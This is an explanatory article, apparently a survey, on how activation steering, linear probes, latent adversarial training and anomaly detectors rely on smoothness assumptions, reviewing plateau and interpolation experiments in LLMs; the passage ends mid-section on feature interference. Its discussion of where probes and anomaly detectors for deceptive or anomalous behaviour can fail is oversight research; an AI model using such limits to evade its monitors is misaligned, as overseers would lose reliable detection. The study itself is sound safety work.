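# Smoothness Assumptions in Activation Steering, Probing, Latent Adversarial Training and Anomaly Detection

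## What smoothness means for a network's activations, and which methods count on it

Activation steering, linear probing, latent adversarial training and anomaly detection are families of techniques for controlling or monitoring large language models. They work on a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, rather than on its input or output text. Researchers use steering to push a model towards a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, probing to detect whether it represents a statement as true, latent adversarial training to harden it against undiscovered attacks, and anomaly detection to flag when it works in an unusual way.

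The techniques also share the assumptions that a small push to an activation has a small effect, that nearby activations represent similar things, and that a straight line between two ordinary activations passes only through ordinary activations. These can all be called "smoothness", but they are separate claims, and a network can satisfy one while badly violating another.

### Activations and the residual stream

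A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the network's vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

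Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running total as the residual stream: the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. With h(ℓ) for the activation after layer ℓ, the update in the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is

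h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

This leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the activation before each part uses it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a vector v that an experimenter adds at layer 10 carries through to the last layer unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. This direct contribution is linear, so doubling v doubles it. The rest of the effect comes from the later layers, each of which reads a changed activation and writes something different. Any nonlinear effect, including an abrupt one, must come from those responses or from the normalisation.

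### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for instance that the text is in French or that the speaker is complaining. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea much of its present currency. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) writes it as a sum,

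h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

where b is a constant, the v's are unit-length directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and each α is the strength of one feature in this particular activation. The sum suggests two simple operations. To measure a feature, project the activation onto its direction (the dot product v·h). To change it, add a multiple of v.

A network can represent more features k than it has dimensions d by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This is possible because, although only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In one of the 2022 toy models, five features share two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature also produces faint readings on the features it overlaps with,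 but this stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to be about one model, layer,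 feature and dataset. They show that the choice of feature alone can change the result by citing researchers who tried to read the board position from the activations of a small model they had trained on moves in the game Othello. Linear classifiers for "black or white stone" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which looks like a nonlinear representation, but linear classifiers for "my stone or yours" reached 99 percent on the same network.

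Lee and colleagues also draw a distinction that matters more here, between how a representation is formed and how it is used. A linear formula may recover a feature from an activation even if the rest of the network does not rely on that direction to produce its output. The hypothesis in its usual form describes how activations are composed, but not how later layers respond when someone moves one. A model could store a feature along a straight line and still respond abruptly when the activation crosses a threshold on that line. Much of the work that cites the hypothesis uses it to justify linear tools, often without testing it for the layer and feature being studied.

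### The four methods

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour as it runs, without changing its weights. The experimenter collects prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other to get the steering vector v. During generation, the experimenter replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives this recipe in its standard form. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Steering Works* that adding a fixed vector amounts to changing a layer's constant term. Every activation therefore shifts by the same αv, wherever it started.

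A linear probe classifies activations without changing them. It scores an activation h with a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant, s = w·h + c, and assigns a label, such as "deceptive" or "honest", depending on whether s exceeds a threshold. Training fits the weights w and the constant c to labelled examples. A flat boundary perpendicular to w divides activation space into the two classes.

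Latent adversarial training is a form of fine-tuning. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and then trains the model to behave well on them. The latent version looks for harmful changes to the activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first half f, which computes the activation, and a second half g, which turns it into an output, and solve

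min over weights, of the sum over examples, of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss( g(f(x) + δ), y )

Here y is the right answer, δ is the perturbation and ε is its maximum length. The inner search finds the most damaging δ, and the outer one adjusts the weights to withstand it. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) distinguishes an untargeted search, which pushes the model away from y, from a targeted one, which pushes it towards a specific bad output. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, uses a targeted search with perturbations shorter than 6.0, applied to the embedding and to layers 8, 16 and 24. Each search takes 16 gradient steps, and fine-tuning takes 500 steps. The method perturbs activations in the hope that failures which are hard to trigger through the input are easier to trigger from inside, not because real attackers are expected to edit activations.

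Anomaly detection starts from cases that the overseers trust. They record the model's activations on those cases, fit a description of the normal cloud, and flag any later activation that falls far outside it. The commonest yardstick is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

with μ the mean of the trusted data and Σ their covariance, a matrix that records how far they spread in each direction. A step in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary therefore counts for more than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot. The detector needs no examples of bad behaviour; *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied the formula in just this way, though to vectors of probe outputs and not to raw activations. An alternative, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the surroundings of a new point are with how crowded the surroundings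 of its nearest neighbours are. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, state the premise openly as a hypothesis: anomalous behaviour will show up inside the network as a statistical outlier.

### Four assumptions that go by one name

Bounded sensitivity is the requirement that the output can never change more than some fixed multiple of the change in the activation. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, and the condition is

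‖f(h₁) − f(h₂)‖ ≤ K ‖h₁ − h₂‖ for all h₁ and h₂

where ‖·‖ is length and K is a constant. For multiplication by a matrix, K is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. When functions follow one another their constants multiply, and a residual layer, which adds its result to its input, has a constant of 1 + L if the added part has constant L, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) sets out. The product grows quickly. A model with 32 layers makes 64 such additions, and if each had L = 1 the bound for the whole stack would be 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

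Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant K over all possible inputs, but it does have one if the inputs stay within a bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that K then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. K is therefore finite for the activations that occur in a real model, but it can be extremely large. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers of 145 million parameters while enforcing an upper bound on K. With K below 10, the model predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly, against 39.4 percent for an unconstrained one. To match the unconstrained model, they had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

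That figure is an upper bound, and the network operates far below it. The largest activation entry in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, on a batch where the unconstrained model reached 148,480. This suggests that nearly every network has bounded sensitivity in the literal sense, but that the bound is rarely useful. A method needs a modest K around the activations it visits, and this has to be measured because multiplying worst cases together can't establish it.

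A first-order approximation is a stronger thing to ask for. It uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives, to predict the result of a step δ:

f(h + δ) = f(h) + J(h)δ + r(δ), with ‖r(δ)‖ ≤ ½ M ‖δ‖²

The remainder r is the error of the forecast, and M bounds how fast the Jacobian changes between points. Doubling the step quadruples the bound on this error. Differentiability guarantees that the forecast is good when the step is small enough, but gives no such guarantee for a large step. Steering assumes that the forecast holds over the step actually taken.

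Some evidence supports treating single layers as approximately linear. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared the Jacobians of each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B at 50 activations, scoring the overlap of their dominant directions from 0 to 1. The scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were around 0.5 in the middle layers, even among prompts about a single concept. This was enough for them to build a working controller. But Lee and colleagues find that steering usually works best in the middle layers, so the linear approximation is weakest roughly where people rely on it most. Small errors in single layers can also add up over many layers.

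Locality of meaning, which involves no derivatives, is the assumption that if h₁ and h₂ lie close together, they represent similar things and lead to similar behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common view that inputs with similar features end up near one another. A probe or an anomaly detector relies on the converse, inferring similar content from nearness, and this inference can fail when many features share few dimensions. Nearness also depends on how distance is measured. Casper and colleagues worried that plain length might mislead because each coordinate of an activation has its own typical range. They also tried a normalised length and saw no clear difference in their results, which is mildly reassuring for latent adversarial training but is little evidence about the other methods.

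The remaining assumption is about the data, not the function. Activations from real text fill only a small part of the available space. Xu and colleagues formalise this by assuming that ordinary activations lie, with high probability, within a small distance of a low-dimensional set, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from that set. These assumptions leave the set's shape open. It might be smooth, so that any small enough patch looks flat, or it might be flat throughout, so that the straight segment between any two of its points stays on it. Steering with large steps needs the set to be flat along the whole step, but in some cases it is clearly curved, as it is for weekdays in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

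| Method | Bounded sensitivity | First-order approximation over the step | Locality of meaning | Flat or smooth data surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Yes, or side effects swamp the intended effect | Yes, if the effect is to scale with steering strength | Yes: the moved activation must mean "same content, more of this feature" | Flat over the length of the step |
| Linear probing | Only for the probe's own score, where it always holds | Only for the probe's own score, where it is exact | Yes: a new case must land on the same side as similar training cases | No, provided a flat boundary separates the classes |
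| Latent adversarial training | Yes, so that one radius ε suits many inputs | Roughly, over each gradient step of the search | Yes: the perturbed activations must resemble those of real failures | Weakly: perturbations must not all lead away from activations that real inputs produce |
| Anomaly detection | Only indirectly, through locality | No | Yes: odd behaviour must appear as distance | Mahalanobis distance: one roughly ellipsoidal cloud. Local outlier factor: comparable crowding among neighbours |

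Steering depends on the most smoothness assumptions because it changes an activation and then relies on all the computation downstream. A probe only reads the activation, so it can work well even when the model's behaviour isn't smooth. An anomaly detector also only reads the activation, but it can be less reliable where a tiny change flips the model's behaviour, because two activations with almost identical anomaly scores can then lead to opposite behaviour.

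Latent adversarial training tolerates some distance from natural activations, though nobody has a principled figure for how much. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs cannot produce every activation, and they count this as an advantage because the search may find failures that no known input triggers. They also clip each perturbed activation to the range of values seen in the current batch, to lower the risk that it lands in an irrelevant region.

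### Kinks, jumps and steep slopes

Most of a transformer cannot produce discontinuities in the strict sense, although people sometimes use that word for a network's sudden changes. At a discontinuity, the output jumps from one value to another without passing through the values in between. Softmax consists of exponentials and division by a positive number, so it has derivatives of every order. So do GELU, a function that many MLPs apply to each neuron, and SwiGLU, the variant used in Meta's Llama 3.

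Normalisation divides an activation by its own spread, which could be zero, so in practice the denominator is √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the coordinates and ε is a tiny positive constant, unrelated to the radius in adversarial training. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that normalisation in this form is Lipschitz, but the constant can be large. With ε at 10⁻⁵, a common setting, the slope near zero spread is about 316 times the layer's learned scale factor, though real activations normally have a spread far from zero. If ε is set to zero, the proof no longer applies, and Newhouse and colleagues found this setting in the published code of an earlier transformer that its designers had meant to be Lipschitz.

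ReLU, the activation function in the original transformer's MLPs, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. ReLU still has bounded sensitivity, with K = 1. However, the error bound for the first-order approximation doesn't hold at the jump, because it assumes that the slope changes gradually. An approximation made just to one side of zero is therefore wrong just past it.

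Literal jumps come from steps that keep only the highest-scoring options. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, a small router scores many MLPs, called experts, and only the k highest-scoring ones run. If the experts ranked k and k+1 have nearly equal scores, an arbitrarily small change in the activation can swap them, and the layer's output then jumps by the weighted difference between the two experts' outputs. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, also creates jumps. The model's probabilities vary smoothly, but a drop from 50.1 to 49.9 percent in the top token's probability can change which token is chosen, and all later text then continues from a different token. Sampling the token at random removes the jump from the probability of each continuation, although each draw still yields a single token.

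In a model without expert routing, the map from an activation to the next-token probabilities is continuous, and with GELU or SwiGLU it is also differentiable. How steep the function is relative to the size of a method's step matters more than whether it is strictly smooth.

### A function that is smooth and still misleads

Take a single number x in place of an activation, and let the output be

y = sigmoid(40(x − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

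x can represent the position along a steering vector, where 0 is the original activation and 1 is the end of the step. When an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, the weight on one of them is exactly the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. So y is that weight if the difference rises from −20 to 20 as x goes from 0 to 1.

This function has derivatives of every order at every point. Its slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 0 and 10 at x = 0.5. A linear approximation at x = 0 therefore predicts that a step to x = 1 will change the output by about 8 × 10⁻⁸, but the true change is almost exactly 1. Adding more terms of the Taylor series would not fix the prediction, because the series around 0 converges only within a distance of about 0.51.

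Bounded sensitivity holds throughout with K = 10, which limits the change in output over a step of length 1 to at most 10. This limit is uninformative because the output always lies between 0 and 1. The error bound for the first-order approximation also holds, but it is equally uninformative. M is about 154 here, so the bound allows an error of up to 77 for the same step.

How far apart two points can be and still have similar outputs depends on where they are. The points 0 and 0.4 have outputs of 0.000000002 and 0.018, which are the same for most purposes. The points 0.45 and 0.55 are four times closer together, but their outputs are 0.12 and 0.88. The long flat stretches are plateaus, and the narrow rise between them is a sharp boundary. Researchers have since measured both in real language models.

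Starting in the middle gives the opposite error. At x = 0.5, the slope of 10 predicts a change of 5 over the remaining half unit, ten times the true change of 0.5. For a step of 0.01 from the same point, it predicts a change of 0.1, close to the true 0.099. The output climbs from 10 to 90 percent within a width of 0.11, and the accuracy of a prediction depends on how large the step is relative to that width. An experimenter who measured the slope perfectly at x = 0 could not tell from it how wide the boundary is, or even that there is one ahead.

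## What happens to the output when an activation is moved

The most direct way to test whether small moves have small effects is to move one activation gradually to another and record the network's output at each intermediate point. Researchers have done this in GPT-2 and in a range of newer models with up to about 9 billion parameters. The output often barely changes over a large move and then changes almost completely over a short one.

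### The interpolation experiment

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They ran the model on both prompts and saved the last token's activation after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. Then they ran the first prompt again and replaced A with a blend, A + α(B − A), where α runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). Replacing an activation mid-run is called activation patching. They did this for 50 evenly spaced values of α, each time letting the remaining layers process the blend and saving the last layer's output vector.

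With F(X) for the last layer's output when X is patched in, the distance the output has moved is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Because the two prompts share every earlier token, patching in B at α = 1 gives exactly the output of the second prompt. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a relative distance that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

If all the layers in between acted as one linear map, the relative distance would simply equal α, and its graph would be a straight line with slope 1. The average slope is 1 whatever the network does, so any flat stretch forces a steeper one somewhere else. (The reverse inference is less safe. An output could travel along a curve while its distance from the start grew steadily, so a straight graph doesn't prove that the network is linear.)

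Other experimenters rotate the activation instead. With a for the original activation and u for a unit vector at right angles to it, the rotated activation is

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

which has the same length at every angle θ. This removes a possible confusion, since the halfway point on a straight line between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either of them, and a change in the output might come from the shortening.

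### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) fed GPT-2 small ten-token snippets of web text and rotated the last token's activation after the first of the model's 12 layers towards random targets. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. When they started from a real activation, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it rose at once when they started from a random point. They drew the random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so that both kinds of starting point lay in roughly the same part of the space.

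Rotating a vector by forty degrees moves its tip by 0.68 times the vector's length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical activation length of about 56 at this layer, so the move is about 38 units long. The paper also reports an average distance of about 40 between two real activations, while Heimersheim and Mendel found about 50. A random push can therefore move an activation nearly as far as the average distance between activations from two unrelated pieces of text and leave the prediction almost unchanged.

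Some of that flatness comes from measuring the change with KL divergence. KL divergence has its minimum at zero change, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum, so the curve would start out level even for a model without plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues saw a step-like KL curve when they perturbed the activation at the end of the model, where no layers remain that could produce a plateau. The random starting points partly control for this, since KL divergence rises immediately from them. But the exact figure of 40 degrees probably depends partly on the choice of KL divergence.

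When the change in output is measured as plain distance at the final layer, there is still a plateau, but it slopes. Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations along straight lines towards other real activations and found that the output distance at first climbed slowly and steadily. On average, the slope stayed within 10 percent of its starting value for the first 30 percent of the way. The steepest rise came at 52 percent of the way on average, and nearly always between 30 and 70 percent. This is probably the most useful description of a plateau for a method that relies on a first-order approximation, since the approximation holds for roughly the first third of the path and then greatly underestimates the output distance.

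Heimersheim and Mendel also gave a less interesting explanation for their result, that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". No text would produce a random starting activation, and the model may just handle such activations badly. This explanation doesn't apply to the experiments that start and end at real activations.

### Sharp boundaries between dissimilar prompts

Whether two prompts have a boundary between them seems to depend on how much they differ in meaning. Janiak and colleagues tried three dissimilar pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. In the pair about the house, the model's top prediction is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". The relative distance stayed low near both ends and jumped in the middle. The gap between the model's scores for the two top predictions changed in the same way, so the jump affects the model's predictions as well as its internal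 vectors. Three similar pairs, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by "mist" or by "dust", gave nearly straight lines.

There is good evidence that dissimilar prompts sit on separate plateaus, but weaker evidence that similar prompts share one. The relative distance divides each curve by its own endpoint, which hides whether the total change was large or tiny, and untrained models, which have no plateaus, also give nearly straight lines. For stronger evidence, Janiak and colleagues took the plane through three real activations and coloured each point by how closely the resulting output matched the outputs of those three. Before training, the plane for OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was a smooth gradient. In the fully trained model, it had patches of solid colour with narrow borders.

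Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", the token vectors that enter the first layer, and put the blend into the question "Are … red?" Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no", and it still treated every blend as a fruit. A gradual change would be expected from the results on similar prompts, because the two words are close in meaning. The paper also uses "smooth" to mean continuous and does not measure steepness, so its results do not rule out sharp boundaries, which can be continuous too. The oddest finding came from the sentence "The most common colour for … is". As the blend moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3, Mistral and the first Gemma model predicted red, then green, then yellow. A point between two activations can therefore have a meaning that is not a mixture of theirs.

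Larger models have sharper boundaries. Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books through OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the typical curve was steeper for larger models. The prompts in each pair no longer share their earlier tokens, so even at α = 1 the model processes B's last activation in A's context, a combination that no text would produce. Depth may also contribute to the steeper curves, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. It is less likely to explain the whole trend in Qwen2, where the two larger models have 28 layers each.

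The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If they are right, locality of meaning is less reliable in larger models, because boundaries separate activations that a smaller model would have treated alike. Whether the trend continues in today's largest models is unknown.

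Plateaus are much larger than the linear pieces of the network. A ReLU network acts as one fixed linear map within each polytope, a many-sided region of activation space in which no unit switches on or off. Qwen2 has smooth gates instead of ReLU units, but the signs of its gates can stand in for whether a unit is on or off. Along paths that seemed to cross a single plateau boundary, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign. A sharp boundary must then come from many small nonlinearities acting together, rather than from a single unit switching. Janiak and colleagues call this evidence indirect because they never measured the size or number of plateaus.

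Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, have since found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They rotated activations and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer behaves atypically. Janiak and colleagues had moved activations in straight lines and measured the effect at the last layer. One of these differences might explain the earlier Gemma result, or the two teams may have used different Gemma models.

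### Where plateaus come from

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, plateaus build up gradually. With each successive layer, the ends of the curve become flatter and the middle becomes steeper. Starting the interpolation at a later layer weakens both effects, because fewer layers remain to sharpen the curve. The number of layers between the patch and the reading matters most, although early layers sharpen the curve somewhat more than late ones. Similarly, in a side experiment by Janiak and colleagues on Qwen2-1.5B, patching after layer 7 gave smoother curves than patching after layer 1 but still left a clear jump near the middle.

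Freezing one part of GPT-2 Large at a time shows which part is responsible for the plateaus. Replacing the attention outputs with their average over all steps of the interpolation, so that they stay constant along the path, hardly changes the plateaus. Doing the same to the MLP outputs removes the plateaus completely. In this model, variation in the MLP outputs is therefore necessary for plateaus and nearly sufficient. Attention could also have produced them, since an attention weight can follow the same flat-steep-flat curve as the sigmoid example.

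LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, was another possible cause of the curves' shape. It divides each activation by its spread, and this division is more sensitive near a boundary because activations there are shorter than those at either end. But a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm gives almost the same curves. This doesn't fully rule out LayerNorm, because the model was originally trained with it and the MLPs may have taken over its role.

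The Frobenius norm of an MLP's Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), computed at each step of the interpolation, also peaks at the boundary, and the peak gets narrower in deeper layers. The number of neurons that change sign per unit of distance rises there too. As in the sigmoid example, a Jacobian computed on a plateau can badly understate the effect of a step that leaves the plateau.

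A made-up example shows how mild layers can add up to a sharp boundary. Let x be the position between two activations, and let every layer apply the same update,

x′ = x − x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

The change is zero at 0, ½ and 1, and everywhere else it moves x towards the nearer end. A single layer has a small effect, turning 0.40 into 0.35, and its slope never exceeds 1.5. After six layers, 0.40 has become 0.002 and 0.60 has become 0.998. The slope at the midpoint is then 1.5⁶, or about 11, slightly steeper than the sigmoid's 10. The example also suggests that the Jacobian peaks narrow with depth because earlier layers have already moved most points towards one end or the other, leaving few near the middle.

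Most of this detail comes from a single old model, but *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the effect mainly to the MLPs in newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien, 2023) found related stretching in networks trained to classify images, which expand the space around the boundaries between classes. Since predicting the next token is also a kind of classification, plateau boundaries in a language model may have the same origin, though nobody has shown this directly.

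The usual explanation for the pull towards the ends is error correction, which would let a model suppress the faint false readings that overlapping features cause. Later layers do weaken disturbances. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the trace of an injected vector decayed exponentially over later layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a more specific mechanism in five of seven model families, where each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. They did not find it in GPT-2 or Phi, which both have plateaus, so plateaus can't require this kind of reversal.

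### Barriers between natural activations

Heimersheim and Mendel's random starting points raise the question of what real activations have that random ones lack. Finlayson and colleagues looked for it in the shape of the space between activations. Their probe is a circle centred on the origin. They chose an activation x, rotated it through all 360 degrees in one plane, and passed every point of the circle through a block of layers f, which turns the circle into some other closed loop:

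η(θ) = f(cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u)

Finlayson and colleagues measured the speed, ‖dη/dθ‖, which is how far the output moves per degree of rotation. The layers squeeze neighbouring points together, relative to other parts of the circle, where the speed is low, and pull them apart where it is high. The researchers chose circles because probing along straight lines had caused problems. Far along a line, the activation becomes so long that the layers do little more than add a constant to it.

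They applied the probe to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared pairs of natural activations with pairs of synthetic ones, either Gaussian or shuffled. They drew the Gaussian activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the natural ones. They made the shuffled activations by swapping each coordinate at random among the natural activations, which preserves the typical range of every coordinate but destroys the relations between coordinates.

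The speed is low around a single natural activation and peaks about 90 degrees away on either side. Synthetic activations sit in similar dips, so the speed at one point does not distinguish the two kinds. But when Finlayson and colleagues drew the circle through two natural activations, a stretch of high speed, or barrier, usually separated their dips, whereas two synthetic activations generally shared one dip. They tested this on 128 new pairs, scoring each pair by the height of its barrier, with zero for a shared dip. The AUROC for telling natural pairs from synthetic ones ranged from 0.938, for Gaussian activations in Qwen, to 0.996, for shuffled ones in OLMo.

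These figures are high, and the Gaussian comparison is the more demanding one because the Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. The barriers between real activations therefore come from structure that those statistics don't capture. They appear only over several layers. When Finlayson and colleagues passed the circle through a single layer, natural and synthetic activations had nearly the same profiles, as expected if plateaus build up gradually.

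Finlayson and colleagues took their natural activations from random documents, so most pairs differed greatly in content. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts. Their results are also in some tension with those of Heimersheim and Mendel, who saw no plateau around random points, whereas Finlayson and colleagues found a dip there. The two studies used different models and measurements, but the contrast may also be one of degree. When Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 comparison with plain distance, random points did have plateaus, though less distinct ones than real activations had.

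### Whether the direction of a move matters

Heimersheim and Mendel reported a second result in 2024, which has held up less well than the plateaus. When they moved real activations towards other real activations and towards random points, the output changed sooner on the way to a real one. This looked like evidence for features, because the difference between two real activations should consist of a few hundred features, while a random direction spreads a push of the same size over thousands. A move towards a real activation should therefore reach the edge of a plateau earlier.

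The comparison was flawed because each direction was computed by subtracting the starting activation from the target. Moving along such a direction removes the original content while adding new content. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead built directions from the difference between two other activations and tested them at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens. Subtracting the starting activation made directions change the output more, and without that subtraction the gap between real and random directions almost vanished. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report saying he had lost confidence in the sensitive-direction result.

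The plateau finding still holds after this correction, because the plateau experiment compared starting points rather than directions. Lee and Heimersheim still saw curves that were flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. However, they measured this by average KL divergence, which exaggerates the flat part.

Later work, using different evidence, suggests that directions do matter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", to get a direction for a single concept. They rotated activations towards these directions and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the downstream change passes a set threshold. Rotation uses only the part of a direction perpendicular to the activation, so the earlier flaw can't affect the results.

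They then compared rotations towards one concept with rotations towards a blend of two, such as wealth and gender, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each concept alone. The blends needed a larger push to break the plateau than they would if only the overall size of the push mattered. Blends of directions built from randomly paired prompts showed almost no such effect. Sensitivity also varied between directions, by a factor of up to about 70 when measured by KL divergence. Two steering vectors of equal length can therefore have very different effects, even from the same starting activation.

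### Activations assembled from features

If an activation is a sum of feature directions, a sum of suitable features should behave like a real activation and have a plateau too. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few learned directions chosen from many thousands. These directions, called latents, are commonly used as a stand-in for a model's features.

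They built the synthetic activations in two main ways. The simpler way was to replace each latent active in a real activation with another that is about equally rare, at the same strength. In the more careful version, they also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They then moved from each synthetic activation towards a random point and recorded how soon the distance at the last layer passed a fixed threshold.

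Real activations could be moved furthest before the output changed much. Synthetic activations from the simpler recipe had the weakest plateaus, weaker even than random points, and those from the more careful recipe did about as well as random points. The autoencoder's inaccuracy explained very little of the gap. Giglemiani and colleagues also measured how quickly the output changes when a real activation is moved towards a synthetic one, and in that test the more careful recipe gave results close to those for real activations. But the directions in that test were computed by subtracting the starting activation, as Heimersheim and Mendel's were, so the plateau test is safer.

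One explanation is that the latents are not the model's true features, and that a sum of the true features would have a proper plateau. Another is that the features in a real activation are related in ways the recipes did not reproduce, such as which ones tend to occur together. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and its results can't distinguish between these explanations. On either explanation, an activation can be a sum of plausible directions at plausible strengths and still be less stable than a real one. This matters for steering because adding a vector to a real activation also produces a synthetic one.

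## Interference between features that share dimensions

Researchers usually explain plateaus as error correction, and they usually think a language model needs error correction because of superposition. This argument depends on how much feature directions overlap, which can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

### How much random directions overlap

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, with unit-length directions v and strengths a. Projecting it onto the direction of feature j gives a reading that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, split into two parts:

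vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first part is the strength of feature j itself, and the sum is the interference.

If a model with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B, stores a million features in random directions, the overlap between two features averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. When 100 features are active at strength 1, their contributions to the reading of another feature have random signs and largely cancel. The remaining noise grows with the square root of the number of active features, so it is about √100/64 ≈ 0.16. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions. In this example, an active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, each give or take 0.16, so a threshold at 0.5 classifies most features correctly.

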